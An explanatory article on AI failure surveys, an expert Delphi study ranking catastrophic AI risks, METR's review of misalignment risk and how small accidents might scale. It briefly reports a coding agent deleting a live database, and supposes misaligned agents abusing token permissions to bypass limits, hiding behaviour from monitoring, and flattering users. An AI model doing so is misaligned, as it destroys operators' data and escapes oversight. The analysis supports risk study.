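### Why three in four businesses report an AI failure

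Exposure is growing among businesses too. Among British businesses with at least 10 employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics. Surveys of businesses can pick up problems that newspapers never reported. *Human by Design* (2026), from the British Standards Institution (BSI), repeats the best-known recent result, that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year. BSI polled 1,287 business leaders in nine countries or regions.

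*Human by Design* gives the figure in its foreword without defining failure, so it depends on what each leader counts as one. That might include both a chatbot giving one customer the wrong opening hours and a deleted database. Surveys with different wording have produced very different results. *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues* (Hale, 2026) reports a survey that counted vulnerabilities as well as incidents, while Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports one about major incidents. Kroll, a risk consultancy, asked about the past two years. Paligo's *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026) covers wrong answers and actions.

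| Survey | What it counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hale | An AI security incident or vulnerability | Four in five |
| Kroll | A security incident involving AI applications or models, in two years | 76% |
| BSI | An AI failure, in one year | 75% |
| Paligo | Materially wrong AI answers or actions, at least monthly | Seven in ten |
| Business Today | A major AI-related security incident, in one year | Nearly one in three |
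| IBM, as Mills reports it | A breach involving an AI model or application | 21% |

The surveys asked different people, so wording may not explain the whole range. But the broad questions produced answers of 70% or more, while the two about major incidents or actual breaches produced about a third or less. The period covered also matters. If each year's incidents struck businesses independently, Kroll's 76% over two years would correspond to about 51% in one. Who failed can also vary. *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* (2026) reports that one in six German companies had experienced incidents, but that survey concerned cyberattacks linked to AI, which are mostly misuse. The Munich Eye's *German companies unprepared for AI-based cyber attacks* calls it a BSI study, which is confusing because Germany's cybersecurity agency has the same initials.

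Whether a business has had any failure at all also depends heavily on its size. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance per year of being involved in an AI failure. A business with 10 employees would then have a 10% chance of at least one failure, and a business with 300 would have a 95% chance. A business with 138 employees would have a 75% chance, the same as BSI's figure, although 99% of its staff would typically not be involved in a failure that year.

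The organisations behind several of these surveys also gain from alarming results. BSI publishes a standard for managing AI and certifies companies that meet it, and Kroll sells advice on risk. This doesn't make their figures false, but they have little reason to choose a narrow definition. Business leaders may overlook failures that their staff corrected quietly, so a survey can miss accidents and overstate how serious the average one was.

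BSI's other results are easier to interpret because they concern what the business has done. Only 38% had a programme for governing AI, and Mills reports that 47% had a formal process for managing AI incidents. A business without such a process may have no agreed definition of failure, so its answer to the main question would be little more than an impression. A more useful survey would ask how many AI errors had cost more than a stated sum, injured someone or stopped work for more than an hour, and how many tasks the business had given to AI in the same period.

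## How likely accidents are compared with other AI risks

Incident records do little to help estimate the probability of something that has never happened, such as an AI accident that kills a million people. Comparisons of the worst AI risks therefore depend on expert judgement and on arguments from smaller failures.

People who ask whether accidents are a bigger risk than misuse or misalignment may be asking which happens most often, does the most expected harm, or is most likely to cause a catastrophe. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. In the invented figures below, each question has a different answer.

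| Kind of event | Events per year | Cost of each | Expected cost per year | Yearly chance of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion | Close to zero |
| Misuse | 100 | $50 million | $5 billion | Close to zero |
| Misalignment | 0.02 | $100 billion | $2 billion | 2% |

Accidents are the most frequent of the three risks, misuse does the most expected harm, and misalignment is the most likely to be catastrophic. The 1,000 accidents cost a total of $1 billion a year. A 2% annual chance of misalignment causing a $100 billion loss has twice that expected cost, although misalignment would cost nothing in 49 years out of 50.

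The comparison also depends on the yearly chance of the $100 billion loss, which nobody could measure. If that chance were 0.5%, misalignment would have an expected cost of $500 million, half that of the accidents. A decade without such a loss would hardly help to show whether the yearly chance was 2% or 0.5%, because the probability of such a decade is 82% in the first case and 95% in the second.

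Small accidents are almost certainly the most common harm from AI, if every wrong answer that wastes an hour of somebody's time counts. Publicised incidents include more deliberate harm than accidental harm, but this partly reflects what people report. Nobody has reliably totalled the cost of AI accidents, so it is unclear which kind of event does the most expected harm. The most systematic evidence on catastrophes comes from asking experts.

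### What 272 experts estimated

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert judged only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

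For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
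| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The Uber crash in Tempe, which killed one person, would be "substantial" on this scale. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the level of the most severe one, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study.

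They answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm over the five years, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the most severe risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
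|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Governance failure | About 14% | 5% to 10% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |
| Lack of robustness | At least 5% | 5% to 10% |
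| Overreliance | At least 5% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Five still exceeded 10% with pragmatic mitigations: the top three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

The intervals for the top risks overlap heavily, so a different group of experts could easily rank these risks differently. The intervals reflect only how much the average might vary between such groups, and don't account for the possibility that the whole field could be wrong in the same direction.

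If the risk were the same every year, 21.5% over five years would be about 4.7% a year. That is more than twice the hypothetical 2% above, which was enough to outweigh a thousand accidents.

### Where accidents fall in the study

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has no separate definition for accidents caused by organisations, which fall under several of its 24 definitions. "False information" consists largely of accidents, because it covers AI systems that "inadvertently" produce or spread incorrect claims. Its 12.8% is the closest figure in the table to an estimate for accidents, but it excludes accidents such as car crashes and deleted databases.

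"Lack of robustness" covers systems that perform unreliably, and "overreliance" includes trusting a system too much in a critical situation. The Uber crash involved both. "Competitive dynamics" refers to races that make developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems, so it is a cause of accidents rather than a separate kind of harm.

The category with the highest figure, "dangerous capabilities", is the broadest. It covers AI systems with abilities that could do mass harm, such as deception or hacking, whether through misuse, misalignment or unintended failure. The high figure therefore does not show that any one of these causes is the main danger. Adding up the accident-related categories would not give a total for accidents, because the same event could belong to several categories and some categories include deliberate harm.

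In their comments, the experts placed similar cases in different risk categories. One cited a coding agent that deleted part of a live database as an example of misalignment, because the agent was pursuing a step in its own plan. Another placed deaths in cars with self-driving features under the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. A third placed the Boeing crashes under lack of transparency, although those aircraft had conventional flight-control software.

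Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by average severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about something the severity scale does not capture. Frequency could be part of the explanation, since a risk that slightly harms a great many people may deserve concern even if it is unlikely to reach the top of the scale.

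### Problems with the percentages

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw about a 20% chance of the two top-rated risks leading to harm "that could kill millions". This is misleading because a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also have counted as catastrophic. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, so the financial threshold is only a hundredth as high as the one for deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

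The figures also combine single disasters with accumulated small losses. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year. A thousand accidents a year at $20 million each would reach $100 billion in five years without a single large accident. So even a perfect estimate on this scale would not give the probability of a single catastrophic event.

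The study's ranking by "expected severity" has a different weakness. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that this is an average of the level numbers, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. A risk that is certain to cause minor harm would score 2. One with a 95% chance of negligible harm and a 5% chance of catastrophe would score

(0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 5) = 1.2.

The first of these risks would cost at most $1 million, while the second would have an expected cost of at least $5 billion. The ranking therefore can't show which risk has the highest expected cost, and it could badly understate rare disasters.

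Little criticism of the study has been published so far. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by one of the researchers, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they would barely change, AI may not have increased the risks, and may only be associated with them because people now use it for nearly everything.

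This is a good objection, and one of the panel experts raised a similar one, asking whether "harm" meant all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The distinction matters for accidents too. If Amazon is right that its December outage could have happened with any developer tool, the outage was an AI accident but AI did not add to the total number of outages.

The experts may also have been too pessimistic. They specialise in AI risk, many of them volunteered, and each rated the dangers they work on. Research on long-range forecasting cited by Saeri and colleagues has found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But those tournaments defined a catastrophe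 as about 800 million deaths, which would exclude most of the outcomes the Delphi experts had in mind.

Eighteen risks of 10% or more do not make a catastrophe nearly certain, because one disaster could belong to many categories at once and the categories have common causes. If the risks were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The experts did not estimate the combined probability.

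For these reasons, the exact percentages are weak evidence. The study is more useful for showing experts' priorities. They considered the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks one of the greatest dangers, and rated misalignment only a few points lower. They answered before the hacking tests of July 2026, which may have changed some of their views.

### Earlier surveys and METR's review

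Older work gives no clearer ranking. The 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge which scenario was responsible. The named scenarios included a superintelligent system taking control, a gradual loss of human influence, war and deliberate misuse, but not an organisational accident. The 75 respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario was clearly judged the most likely. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before ChatGPT.

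The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts both unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions. This grouping is reasonable, but it means that a "malfunction" could be an invented citation or an AI system escaping human control.

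*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This is good evidence that researchers are concerned, but it doesn't show which risk concerns them most, because they could favour a slowdown over accidents, misuse or misalignment.

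In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

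This is compatible with the Delphi experts' 17%, because METR was judging one company's models at one time, while the experts were considering every developer over five years. If METR is right, the risk should grow as models become more capable, unless safeguards improve too. The same would apply to accidents that stay small only because AI systems can't yet do much damage.

### From small accidents to catastrophic ones

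None of the accidents in the earlier cases came anywhere near a million deaths. Some people nevertheless treat them as warnings of something far worse. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, argue that AI developers could cause a disaster by accident. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Organisations that use AI keep having accidents because of weaknesses such as excessive permissions and missing tests.
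2. Organisations with the same weaknesses will give AI systems control over things that could cause a catastrophe if they failed.
3. The safeguards in those places will sometimes fail together.
4. Organisations will not learn quickly enough from smaller accidents to prevent this.

If all four are true, a catastrophic accident is a real possibility, and it becomes more likely the longer they remain true. How likely it is depends on how often the safeguards fail and how much the AI systems control.

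There is good evidence that accidents keep happening, but it is harder to show that they could become catastrophic. An argument that leaves out the steps between an accident and a catastrophe can make almost any mistake look like the start of one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how today's AI systems could come to threaten humanity.

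#### Limited reach

Most AI accidents can do only limited harm because the system has access to very little. The PocketOS agent could delete one company's data, but it could not have caused a famine. Organisations that run the most dangerous technology also tend to be more careful than a small software company, and a nuclear plant's operators, for example, would probably not leave a credential with full access in an unrelated file.

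This is the best objection to the argument, but it depends on organisations continuing to keep AI away from dangerous systems, or at least limiting what it can do there. The Delphi expert who described the coding agent asked readers to imagine the same deletion in a database of airline passengers. Another thought catastrophe was possible if fragile AI components supported critical infrastructure or defence with no fallback. Neither expert gave evidence that an organisation was about to use AI in these ways.

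Even with wide access, one cannot simply scale up from small accidents. Suppose that 1,000 AI accidents a year cost at least $1 million each. A $100 billion accident would be 100,000 times as large, or five tenfold increases. If accidents become 10 times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, the yearly number costing at least $100 billion would be

1,000 ÷ 10⁵ = 0.01,

or one a century. If they become 30 times rarer with each increase, the number would be 1,000 ÷ 30⁵, or about one in 24,000 years. Nobody has good enough data on large AI accidents to choose between these figures.

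Extrapolation could also make the danger look too small. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* discusses "dragon-kings", extreme events that may belong to a different class from ordinary ones. If they do, even perfect records of small accidents could be a poor guide to the largest ones.

#### Learning from failure

People also learn from accidents. Railway began delaying deletions after PocketOS lost its data, and ATG rewrote its software after the crash in Tempe. Commercial aviation became very safe partly because investigators studied crashes and near misses and published what they learned. If the same happens with AI, frequent small accidents might make a large one less likely.

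The record in AI is less encouraging so far. xAI added safeguards after Grok's failure in May 2025, but they did not cover the code that caused another failure in July. Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 over closed freeway areas and again in November over closed freeway lanes. Organisations are also slow to learn from each other's failures, especially when a company disputes what happened or publishes no investigation.

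Organisations learn best from failures that are frequent, visible and similar to each other. A new model can fail in new ways, so experience with its predecessor may be out of date. Some accidents may also have no small version to learn from.

One expert on the Delphi panel was more hopeful about companies' motives, arguing that developers have good reason to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because it would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry. The expert proposed that developers form and own an insurance company, through which they could set minimum standards and police each other. The expert thought this might work within one country but was less certain about competition between states.

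#### Many organisations using the same model

Accidents can become larger even if no organisation gives AI more control. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use a different AI system to help set drug doses, and each system has a 1% chance per year of a dangerous failure. On average, 10 hospitals a year would have a failure, and their staff could send patients elsewhere. Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same model, and there is a 1% chance per year of an update that makes it fail everywhere. The average is still 10 hospital failures a year, but all 1,000 hospitals would fail at the same time, about once a century.

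The chance of a disaster that overwhelms every hospital at once has changed, even though the number of accidents per hospital and the expected number of failures have not. An incident database might show no failures for decades, which would look like an improvement.

This is one reason to doubt that limits on each user's system are enough. GPT-4o's flattery reached hundreds of millions of people because they all used the same service. But a shared model is also easier to fix, since the provider can correct it for everyone. A shared model is most dangerous when the harm is quick and irreversible, or when nobody notices it for a long time.

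#### Growing autonomy

When an AI system only gives advice, a person has to act on it, which leaves time for somebody to object, whereas an agent with the right permissions can act immediately. As agents take on longer tasks, people will see fewer of the steps, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

One Delphi expert predicted that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a human software engineer 40 to 80 hours. The expert was worried about misaligned systems carrying out long cyberattacks, but an agent that misunderstood an ordinary instruction could also do a lot of damage during such a task. Another expert expected a growing number of AI systems with narrow goals, such as increasing profits or managing a power grid, to cause many smaller harms, and thought this more likely by 2030 than one superintelligent system taking control.

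The danger could be greater if organisations came to depend on many agents that interact with each other. A panel member feared that people might lose track of such a network but need it too much to turn it off. They would then lose the remedy that worked for Grok and GPT-4o. This scenario is speculative, but an organisation could check whether it can still do its essential work with its AI systems switched off.

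Shared models and growing autonomy make the argument from small accidents to catastrophe more plausible than it was a few years ago. They don't make a catastrophe likely by themselves, because limits on what AI systems control could still prevent one. Of the argument's four premises, the one about AI control over dangerous systems is probably the most uncertain, and organisations can do more to keep it false than any of the others.

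### What a decade without a catastrophe can show

It is tempting to take comfort from the fact that no AI accident has yet killed a million people. Suppose there have been ten years without a catastrophe, and that each year had the same independent chance, *p*, of producing one. The chance of ten clear years would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest value of *p* that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which ten clear years would have had only a 5% chance:

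(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 26%. They are also compatible with a risk of one in a million, so the 26% figure is not evidence that the danger is high. Ruling out a yearly risk above 2% with the same confidence would take about 149 years without a catastrophe.

The Delphi experts' highest figure, 4.7% a year, also fits such a record, because it would give about a 62% chance of ten clear years.

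The calculation assumes that all years are alike, which is clearly false for AI. Ten years ago, AI systems could not run code for hours or manage a company's servers, and far fewer people used them. The quiet years are therefore even weaker evidence about the next ten than the calculation suggests.

Counting safe tasks instead of safe years still cannot rule out many catastrophes a year. If AI agents had completed a billion tasks without a catastrophe, the rate would be below about 3 per billion at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, 10 billion tasks the next year would lead to about 30 catastrophes.

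Near misses are more informative. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, investigators can look for cases in which one or two failed and estimate how often this happens. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, for example, a software maintainer's refusal stopped malicious code that the test's own limits had failed to stop. Such estimates would understate the risk of a catastrophe if one fault could disable all three safeguards at once.

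### How weak organisations raise all three risks

Money spent on preventing accidents, misuse or misalignment often reduces the other two risks as well, because the same weakness can lead to all three. If an access token has excessive permissions, an agent can delete a database by mistake, a thief who steals the token can delete it on purpose, and a misaligned agent can use the token to get around a limit. Narrowing the token's permissions reduces all of these risks.

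A company that seldom checks what its AI systems are doing will be slow to notice a fault, an attacker or a model that hides its behaviour. In the July 2026 hacking tests, a sealed network would have protected outsiders from both the organisers' mistakes and the models' misalignment.

Some Delphi experts made a similar point about underlying causes. One placed competition "upstream" of many other risks, because developers under pressure cut corners on safety. Another called governance failure a direct cause of racing and unsafe deployment. If they are right, the study's separate percentages for competition, governance failure and misalignment partly cover the same danger at different stages.

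Improving permissions and monitoring, which reduces several risks at once, can make an organisation safer than spending all its money on the most frightening risk. Suppose an organisation has a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident, a 1% chance of serious misuse and a 1% chance of serious harm from misalignment. If these rarely coincide, the chance of at least one is about 4%. Eliminating misuse would reduce that to about 3%, while halving all three risks would reduce it to about 2%.

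Some measures help mainly with one kind of risk. Making an AI system refuse to help people build biological weapons does little to stop it from deleting customer records by accident, and checking legal citations won't stop a fraudster. Other measures can reduce one risk but increase another. For example, publishing a detailed account of an accident helps other organisations avoid it, but may also show attackers weaknesses they could exploit.

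An organisation's competence does not protect people if it intends harm. A government that builds autonomous weapons may test them carefully, restrict access to them and investigate every near miss. These precautions would make an accident less likely, but the weapons would also work better when the government chose to use them.
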